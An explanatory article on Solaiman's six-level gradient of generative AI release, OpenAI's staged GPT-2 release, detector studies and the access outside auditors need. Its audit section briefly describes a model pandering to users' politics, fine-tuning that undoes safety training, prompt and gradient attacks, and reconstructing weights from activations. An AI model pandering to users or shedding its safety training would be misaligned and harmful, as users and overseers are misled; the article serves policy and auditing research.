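# Irene Solaiman's gradient of generative AI release, and staged access

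## What is the gradient of release, and what does each level give outsiders?

The gradient of release is a framework for describing how much access a developer gives outsiders to a generative AI system, which produces text, images, code or other media. Irene Solaiman, an American researcher in AI policy, proposed it in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She distinguishes six levels of access, whereas people often call these systems simply open or closed. The levels range from a system that nobody outside the developer can use to one whose every part is public.

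Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, a language model the company released in stages. She later joined Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, and has been its Chief Policy Officer since 2025.

A trained model is essentially a large set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The number of these weights, or parameters, is a rough measure of the model's size; BLOOM, one of the models Solaiman discusses, has 176 billion. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour, for instance to make it follow instructions. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, limit their number and cut users off.

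### What a developer can release

Solaiman sorts the parts of a generative system into three groups. The first is the model, meaning its weights and any means of querying, adapting or examining it. The second contains components for risk analysis, such as the training and fine-tuning data, documentation of how the developer chose and collected the data, information about the crowdworkers who helped adapt the model, and evaluation results. The third contains components for replication: a technical paper on the training process, the training code, the configuration settings, and records of the training run such as the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

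The groups overlap, because rebuilding a model exactly also requires its original training data, and outsiders can study the replication components for bias as well as to learn how to build the model. Developers withhold data because of concerns about privacy, consent and intellectual property, and training code and settings because of concerns about competition and misuse. Solaiman rates the training code and settings as high-risk because people can repurpose them for harmful systems.

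Solaiman asks developers to weigh six considerations before they choose a release method. The first, concentration of power, favours openness, because few organisations have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build large systems, and closed release lets them set the direction of the field. The second, unequal performance and social harm, also favours openness, because a system that few kinds of people helped to shape is more likely to work badly for some groups. The third, misuse such as deepfakes and disinformation, favours restricting access, though Solaiman adds that attackers can exploit some systems through queries alone. The fourth, auditability, concerns who inspects a system and how much access they need to do it properly. The fifth is accountability. Solaiman finds it unclear who should answer when a system contributes to harm, and notes that wider reach makes harm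 more likely. The sixth is that any limit on access or content involves a value judgment. For example, a filter may fail to tell sexual content from ordinary nudity, and cultures disagree about which of the two needs blocking.

Solaiman gives no formula for weighing one consideration against another. Her central figure reduces them to one tradeoff, where outside audits and community research get easier as a system becomes more open, but risks get harder to control.

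### The six levels

Solaiman derived the levels from systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, and she classifies each system by how its developer first released it.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What control the developer keeps | Solaiman's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to publish, if anything | All of it | Gopher (DeepMind), Imagen (Google) |
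| Staged release | Use whatever the developer has released so far | The timing of each step, and the option to stop | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted access | Enter inputs and see outputs through a website or app | Weights, interface, filters, user accounts | Midjourney |
| API access | Query the model by program, and sometimes fine-tune it | Weights, logs, rate limits, the power to revoke access | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
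| Downloadable | Run, examine and fine-tune the model on their own hardware | The licence, and the choice of who first gets a copy | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Do all of that, study the training data and try to rebuild the model | The licence at most | GPT-J (EleutherAI), BLOOM (BigScience) |

At the most closed end of the gradient, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists. Gopher, a language model, and Imagen, an image generator, were also closed, but their developers announced them. Outsiders learn little from such announcements because a company can pick its examples. Solaiman mentions releases that showed only animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could judge how the systems depicted people.

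Staged release means releasing a system in steps over time, with risk research between the steps. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. There is no standard timetable, and Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

Hosted access limits users to what the developer's interface allows, usually simple input and output. Midjourney's users, for example, reached its image generator through a website or a bot on the chat service Discord. This gives researchers little to study, but users need almost no expertise or equipment. Solaiman observes that an easy dialogue interface such as ChatGPT's lets a broader range of people interact with a model, which also raises more concern about misuse.

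API access suits researchers better because a program can send thousands of systematically varied queries. Its usefulness depends on which functions the developer enables. The original GPT-3 API offered only querying, but an API can also offer fine-tuning. Outsiders can sometimes learn more than the developer has disclosed. EleutherAI, a research collective, used its evaluation software through OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models. Solaiman connects API access with structured access, in which outsiders can study a model without receiving its weights and the developer can track what they do.

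Outsiders can do much deeper work with a downloadable (or open-weight) model, including changing the model itself. Such a model differs from a fully open system because the developer withholds some component, often the training data. Downloading a model helps only people who can run it. OPT-175B has 175 billion parameters. At the common two bytes each, the weights alone take up about 350 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer's graphics card holds.

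Solaiman calls a system "fully open" only if every component has a basic level of access and documentation, though she accepts that the detail will vary. Her main examples come from groups founded on openness. EleutherAI released the language models GPT-J and GPT-Neo along with the Pile, the dataset used to train them. BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, developed BLOOM through more than 30 working groups, whose work ranged from the dataset to the carbon footprint.

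The distinctions still fit the field in late 2026. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, applied them to current systems in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight models. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia come with data and code. Claude and the GPT line stay on their makers' servers. OpenAI also published a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, so one company can release different models at different levels. Lambert cites Solaiman for the idea of a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the prime example of something in between, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data.

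### Which safeguards work where

Many of the measures a developer can take against misuse require the model to run on the developer's own machines. One is rate limiting, commonly done with a token bucket. Each user has an allowance that drains with use and refills over time, and the server refuses requests when it is empty. The developer can also log inputs, require an account and revoke access. None of these measures works on a copy of the weights running on someone else's computer.

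Content filters can accompany a model at any level of release, but a user who downloads the system can disable them. Even active filters can miss harmful content: researchers who tested the one on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, found that it mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. Users who download a model can often avoid fixed responses to risky inputs too, since developers usually build these into the interface. Retraining changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy keeps the new behaviour, though the recipient can fine-tune it again.

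Licences still apply after a model is downloaded, but they are hard to enforce. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which sets conditions on how people may use a model and leaves enforcement to the model's owner. The owner of a downloadable or fully open system cannot watch what users do, and going to court takes time and money. More recent licences have added commercial conditions but have not solved this problem. Lambert reports that the Kimi K3 licence requires services that run the model for customers to have a separate agreement if they are above a threshold of $20 million, and he notes that much of this kind of licensing has never been tested in court.

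A few measures depend less on the level of release. Documentation, such as a model card that describes a model's abilities and limits, works at every level because it doesn't rely on restricting users. Detection tools, which try to recognise machine-made text or images, also work on outputs from any source, but they get less reliable as the outputs improve. In 2023 Solaiman found no prominent example of a large public deployment that had succeeded with watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in outputs. She thinks no single control is enough and advises developers to have several in place on the day of release.

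The strength of gated access depends heavily on what is being gated. A developer who gates a hosted model or an API admits only approved people and can remove them later, although people still share screens and passwords. A developer who gates a download can choose only the first recipients, since any of them may pass the weights on. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but points out that it leaves the developer deciding who gets in, which is the concentration of power that openness was supposed to reduce.

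### Releases from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman also plotted prominent systems by date and release method. Closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly released towards the open end of the gradient, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Across text, images, audio and video, the number of new systems and the number of closed ones both rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind accounted for most of the closed systems. OpenAI chose release methods in the middle of the gradient more often than any other company.

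The survey cannot show that the GPT-2 release made the field more cautious. Models grew during the same years, and large companies built most of the big ones. Solaiman mentions that developers may have closed powerful models because they pose greater risks, but commercial motives would produce the same pattern.

Solaiman drew her sample from existing trackers and calls it non-exhaustive. It includes only base models, not the versions that developers later fine-tuned with human feedback. It also cannot include systems that developers never announced, so it probably undercounts the closed end of the gradient. Because she sorts systems by their original release method, the survey is a poor guide to what outsiders could access at the end of 2022. GPT-2, for example, appears as a staged release even though anyone can now download it.

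### Do the six options form one scale?

Staged release differs from the other options on the gradient because it is a schedule, and each step can provide any of the other kinds of access. With GPT-2, the first step gave the public downloadable weights for the smallest version. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked before then. Solaiman places staged release next to fully closed, even though someone with a copy of the small GPT-2 could do more to it than a Midjourney user can do to Midjourney.

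Gating is also a separate choice. Solaiman discusses hosted, API and downloadable access under one heading, as technical forms that a developer may gate or open to everybody. If one developer sends its weights to fifty approved laboratories and another sells API access to anyone with a credit card, only the laboratories can examine the model's internals, but far more people can use the API. Which release is more open depends on whether one cares about how deep the access goes or how many people have it.

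When the model, the date and the group of users are the same, five of the options can be ordered so that each includes the access given by the one before. Hosted access gives more than a closed system, an API normally allows what a hosted interface does and more, a person with the weights can set up a private API, and a fully open release adds the data and code. This ordering can fail when two releases differ in more than one respect, and real releases usually do.

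Releases often differ in which components they make available. A developer can publish weights and keep the data secret, publish a dataset and no model, or document a model thoroughly without letting anyone use it. Solaiman acknowledges that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components and details" of a release.

Later work has mostly tried to fill that gap. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), by Basdevant, François and colleagues, came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. It separates the components of a model (datasets, code and weights, each with subdivisions) from attributes that can attach to any component (documentation, licensing and safeguards). It also places the model in a wider system, with chips and software libraries below it and the user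 interface above. The separation matters for safety because a chatbot built on an open model can have an external content filter that the bare model lacks, so a judgment based on the weights alone may be wrong about the product.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, turned the idea of components into a scoring method. They rated each system on 14 dimensions as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and added up the points. They scored 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers advertise them as open. As an example, they compared BloomZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, with Meta's Llama 2. Both have downloadable weights, though Meta asks users to fill in a form. BigScience, which made BloomZ, also published the training code and documented its data in detail. Meta shared only scripts for running the model, described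 its training data as a new mix from public sources, and withheld the more than one million human comparisons it had used for fine-tuning.

Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Solaiman's scheme would put them all in the downloadable level, together with a model like Nemotron that comes with much of its data, so the scoring adds information. But a total score also ranks systems along a single line. If each dimension earns equal points, a system with open weights and secret data ties with one that has open data and secret weights, provided they match elsewhere. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recognise this problem and suggest that users give more weight to the dimensions they need. They are most critical of judging openness by one feature, such as the availability of weights, which they consider among the most effective methods of "open-washing" (claiming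 credit for openness without disclosing much).

A model's classification can also depend on its licence. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed on a shared vocabulary that describes openness as a spectrum with four tiers, from "Weights Available AI" up to "Open Source AI with Open Data". A licence that restricts use puts a model in the lowest tier. BLOOM, which Solaiman classes as fully open, has such a licence, so it would be in the lowest tier however much data BigScience published with it. Both classifications are valid, because Solaiman's depends on what outsiders can obtain, while the G7's also depends on what they may legally do with it.

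Counting the released components also does not establish what people can do with them. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, separate the properties of a release from the actions it makes possible and the effects people want from it. Their example is a model that passes a checklist because its licence permits modification, but that most people cannot modify because fine-tuning takes more computing power than they can afford. Solaiman made a similar point about hardware in 2023, and in 2025 she and six co-authors built a revised framework around it. The framework distinguishes availability (whether a component has been released) from accessibility (whether people have the money, tools and skill to use it).

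The component frameworks also have a gap, at the more closed end of the range. Basdevant and colleagues cover only systems whose weights are at least downloadable, and the lowest G7 tier starts there too. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse include ChatGPT only as a closed point of comparison. These frameworks are therefore little help in choosing between a public API, a gated API and a staged release, the cases in which a developer tries to give researchers access while keeping control of the weights.

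## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate social media abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset.

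When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people often say OpenAI described the model that way. OpenAI expected other groups to reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

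The stronger version came from the press. The Next Web described how OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, later called one such headline overwrought. But OpenAI's handling of the press contributed to the reaction. Rowan Zellers, who led work on a similar model called Grover, pointed out in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that OpenAI demonstrated the full model to journalists but initially gave researchers working on defences only a weaker one.

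### The four releases

In February OpenAI had no public schedule for the larger models and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's original position.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
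| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of its report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, the updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three model sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI did not release the full training data at any stage. The public sample had about 260,000 documents, roughly 3% of the total, so GPT-2 was downloadable but not fully open.

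In 2025 OpenAI revised its view of the GPT-2 decision, describing it as excessive caution from a time when the company expected very powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release already followed the approach OpenAI now favours, learning from each deployment before the next. The releases from May onwards fit his account well, but the February announcement fits it less well because OpenAI had not yet committed to releasing anything more.

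### Early access for four partners

OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readers judge generated text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions. Some partners received the model, and others received a secure interface for generating text.

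*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's agreement with its partners. A partner could use the model only for the approved purposes listed in the contract, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds alone. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, and either side could end it with 30 days' notice.

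These terms gave the partners much less independence than researchers who download a model. OpenAI chose the partners, approved their uses of the model and saw their results first. The safety clause should prevent OpenAI from blocking a paper just because it is embarrassing. But evidence that people can misuse a model is both embarrassing and relevant to safety, and the published summary mentions no outside party who could settle a dispute about OpenAI's motive. Unlimited liability probably also discourages smaller institutions, since a university could face a claim of any size if its copy leaked.

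There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a result. It published Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt GPT-2, even though this was awkward to print while releasing the full model. But the partners' work was closely tied to OpenAI's. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers co-authored OpenAI's report, and OpenAI generated the stories for Cornell's larger survey. The November report contains detailed results from only these two partners, so OpenAI released the full model while the other two were still working.

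The arrangement was also hard to extend to more people. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard approach would suit every partner. Zellers's team used a lighter process for the largest version of Grover. They checked researchers who applied and gave the weights to more than 30 teams, though Zellers found this slow too.

### How convincing was the text?

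In the first study of the Cornell research, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger models and picked the most readable three or four. Readers found the 355 million parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two largest models' articles credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real articles. Because people selected the samples, the study is better evidence of what a propagandist with an editor could achieve than of what automatic mass production could.

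A second study removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about a North Korean ship, and a program stripped out stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 online respondents each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355 million parameter model, 6.72 for the 774 million one and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

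OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model in November. The argument makes sense only because the 774 million parameter model was already public. Each step can look small next to the one before, even if the series adds up to a large change. The larger increase came with the August release, before Kreps and McCain's second report, which is dated October.

To test a different risk, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist texts, then had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its source, and software that sorted the outputs by topic could largely separate the ideologies. This showed that someone could produce such text, but the researchers had not yet tested whether it would fool or persuade anybody.

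### Could smaller models prepare people for the largest?

If platforms can recognise machine-written text, they can remove it. OpenAI's first detector was simple and classified texts by the words and word pairs they contained. Half the test texts came from GPT-2, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% on text from the largest. OpenAI later fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, and reached about 95% on the largest model's output.

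That accuracy is still too low for automatic use. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine-written articles and 495 of the human ones, so more than four in five flagged articles were written by people.

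The detection tests also bear on the main idea behind staged release, that people can use a small model to prepare for a larger one. The results depend on how each word of the text is chosen. GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, and nucleus sampling chooses only from the most likely ones, taking just enough to reach a set total probability. Text generated this way was the hardest for OpenAI's detectors to recognise.

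OpenAI trained one detector on nucleus-sampled text from the smallest GPT-2 model and another on such text from the largest. It tested both on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 nucleus-sampled texts from the largest model. The first detector was right 79.3% of the time and the second 96.0%. A detector trained on text from the 774 million parameter model scored 95.7%. Outsiders could therefore have trained a detector almost as accurate as the second once that model was released in August, but not with only the smallest model, which was released in February.

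OpenAI had partly dealt with this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, including the models it was still withholding. Outsiders could therefore train detectors on the largest model's output without having the model. But OpenAI had generated the samples with only two methods, one that could choose any possible word and one that chose from a fixed number of the most likely words (top-k sampling). A detector that OpenAI trained on the largest model's top-k text scored only 73.3% on text the same model produced with a third method, nucleus sampling. Training on a mixture of methods helped, but researchers need access to the model to study a method that the published samples leave out.

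### How much time did the delay buy?

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had no good reason to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described their reaction as largely negative. Machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar called OpenAI's conduct the "opposite of open" in a tweet quoted by Packt Hub, and accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Fellow machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. Lipton expected that tens of labs could each have produced something like it within a month or two, and asked what withholding it achieved.

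OpenAI had already addressed this objection in its announcement, saying that it expected replication and wanted to gain some time. When a reader pointed this out to Lipton, he replied that addressing an objection is different from answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was a poor way to begin a serious discussion.

Lipton was right that others could replicate GPT-2, but public copies took longer than he expected. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and none had publicly released a full-size model. Some of this delay came from other developers' restraint. Hugging Face, the Grover team and AI21 Labs all held back larger models that year. OpenAI saw this as a sign that caution was spreading, although the Grover team had its own analysis of the risks and may have been cautious anyway.

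The full-size replication in *OpenGPT-2*, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, appeared after the August release. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's public code, rebuilt the dataset from links on Reddit, and trained a 1.5 billion parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Its scores were similar to GPT-2's on most of their tests. They published the weights, arguing that many others could replicate GPT-2 and that researchers needed such models to develop defences. Because Grover's code was public, OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model had less effect.

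Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had earlier trained his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July. After talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he announced on 13 June that he would not. He still stood by most of his original case for release, but he had come to think that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, so that they would already be in the habit when someone built a truly dangerous model.

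Leahy's decision kept little out of circulation, because his copy was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but lacked some details of its method. The two replications suggest that withholding details could slow some people down considerably without stopping a well-prepared team.

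By November, the delay provided very little protection. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Did it prevent misuse?

OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, especially for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the first release, so the way OpenAI announced the model may have created some of the interest it was monitoring.

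This monitoring was least effective against the most capable attackers. Solaiman and colleagues consider well-resourced groups, such as those with state backing, the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse GPT-2. Such groups rarely plan in public, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out misuse by such groups.

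Even complete monitoring could not have shown whether the delay worked, because one would expect little misuse whether the delay had held attackers back or GPT-2 was not very useful to them. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which a developer released an equally capable model all at once to an equally unprepared public.

Some evidence favours the second explanation. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing text from GPT-2 without a person checking it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later compared predictions of misuse to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes the comparison and adds that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 by 2024. If GPT-2 came too early to be much use to attackers, the delay probably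 prevented little misuse.

### Would immediate release have been safer?

Some critics argued that withholding the model made people less safe. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as Photoshop did. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes help, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

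Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replying that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Cornell results also raise doubts about how quickly the public learns. After months of headlines about GPT-2, some respondents suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story. Many who noticed errors explained them away. Zhang could answer that a full release would have taught people more than headlines did, which OpenAI's staged release did not test.

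Zellers made a more technical case for sharing weights. The largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious attacker could build a better one, while defenders needed strong generators to study. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* had reported that Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Zellers also doubted that a restricted interface would be a good compromise, because it would probably either fail to stop misuse or hinder defensive research.

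OpenAI's tests partly contradict the first of these arguments. A detector based on RoBERTa outperformed one based on a GPT-2 model of equal capacity, so the best detector isn't necessarily the generator. Researchers still need plenty of the generator's text to train a detector, but a developer can publish that text or supply it through an interface. For studies like Middlebury's, they need the weights or a way to fine-tune the model remotely. Zellers's team eventually released the largest Grover model to everyone because they thought this would do little harm now that other large models were public.

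### The report's recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to judge benefits or harms before publication, so they advise AI developers to build frameworks for weighing one against the other. Solaiman's gradient, published four years later, is one attempt to make release choices clearer.

They also call for better ways to share risk research with outsiders. A system could vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as some genomics projects do with data. But every additional partner makes a leak more likely, and private sharing could further disadvantage researchers who have little computing power.

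Their last recommendation is better communication between organisations. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other labs would publish similar models, and it later struggled to learn how far replication efforts had got. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success.

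## How much outside research do the intermediate options allow?

Whether a release option allows enough research depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Cornell's team needed only samples of GPT-2's text to survey readers, whereas Middlebury's had to fine-tune the model on extremist writing.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches auditing techniques to the access they require. With black-box access, researchers can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as next-word probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly). "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer made the model, including the training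 data, code and internal test results.

### What each kind of research needs

| Research | Access it needs | Where outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour and bias, attacking the model with hand-written prompts | Queries | Hosted access for a few queries, an API for thousands |
| Measuring how likely a given answer is | Output probabilities | Some APIs, downloadable models |
| Looking for abilities that safety training hides | Fine-tuning | Some APIs, downloadable models |
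| Interpretability (studying how the model works inside), attacks guided by gradients | Weights, or remote use of the internals | Downloadable models |
| Tracing a behaviour to its cause in training | Training data and methods | Fully open systems |

Researchers can learn a lot from queries alone. Casper and colleagues accept that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts that people wrote by hand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because queries test how the system behaves in practice and can be used regardless of its internal design.

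But nobody can try every possible input, so a query study that finds no failures is weak evidence that there are none. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can query the model and compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions the auditor thinks of. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. Success is less informative, since a model can represent a user's politics internally without pandering to them.

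Output probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, the researcher can calculate the rate from one run by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word, but only for an answer whose wording is known in advance.

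Fine-tuning lets researchers test what a model could do if someone removed its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still be capable of fulfilling them, which matters most if users can fine-tune the model or if the weights might leak.

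Access to training data helps researchers find the causes of a model's behavior. Auditors of widely used datasets have found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Researchers who could only query a finished model might infer that such material was in its training data, but they could hardly tell where it came from.

### Can researchers study a model they don't hold?

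Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers could permit much of this research without giving away the weights. The weights are a file that people can copy, but a developer can keep that file and still let people use the model. Structured access means controlling how people use the model and preventing them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those controls.

GPT-2's staged release was not structured access by this definition, because OpenAI could not control a version once it was public. Shevlane calls the release selective disclosure and thinks that approach rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its text, because the chatbot's output was often offensive. It was unusable without such code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

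Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer an interpretability program, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) then looked for the minimum access that would support a given study, so that developers could allow safety research while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

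Casper and colleagues went further with "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any process on a model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. This would allow every white-box technique they list, so an API could in principle support everything in the table above except the last row. Such an interface is hard to build safely because some information that looks harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let the recipient reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests. Auditors could instead develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Developers could also host auditors on site, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors.

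Developers have usually offered much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often got only black-box access, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones.

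Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a significantly more capable model would require letting evaluators fine-tune it, see its output probabilities and learn more about its training. They reserve full white-box access for the largest advances, or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

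By September 2026 some evaluators were getting more information but still had little time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had ten business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for interview.

### What does it cost to use an open model?

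Downloadable weights avoid the developer's restrictions, but they don't guarantee accessibility. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides accessibility into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money people need. Technical usability covers whether they can operate the system, which depends on factors such as interfaces, fine-tuning tools and their own skills. Utility covers whether the system suits their purpose, including the languages and types of input it handles. For example, researchers studying how models interpret photographs could not use Llama 3.1, which had public weights but accepted only text, while the closed GPT-4 accepted images.

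Their main example of resourcing is the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter), the weights need 810 GB of memory. To handle its maximum input of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model also needs a cache of about 123 GB to avoid repeating earlier calculations. The total of 933 GB requires twelve graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each. At about $25,000 each, they cost $300,000, not including servers and electricity. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision cuts the minimum to eight GPUs and $200,000. Fully fine-tuning the model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which requires 41 GPUs and costs just over $1 million at the same price per GPU.

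The leading open-weight models have since become much larger. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. At 16-bit precision, its weights alone would fill 5,600 GB, or seventy of the same GPUs, costing $1.75 million. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would reduce this to eighteen GPUs and $450,000, but compression can make a model perform worse.

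For a small study, a closed API is far cheaper than running a copy of Llama on a laboratory's own machines. At the prices in *Beyond Release*, sending 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and getting answers of the same length would cost $90 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $200 with GPT-4. The closed models were therefore more usable for a laboratory with a few thousand dollars.

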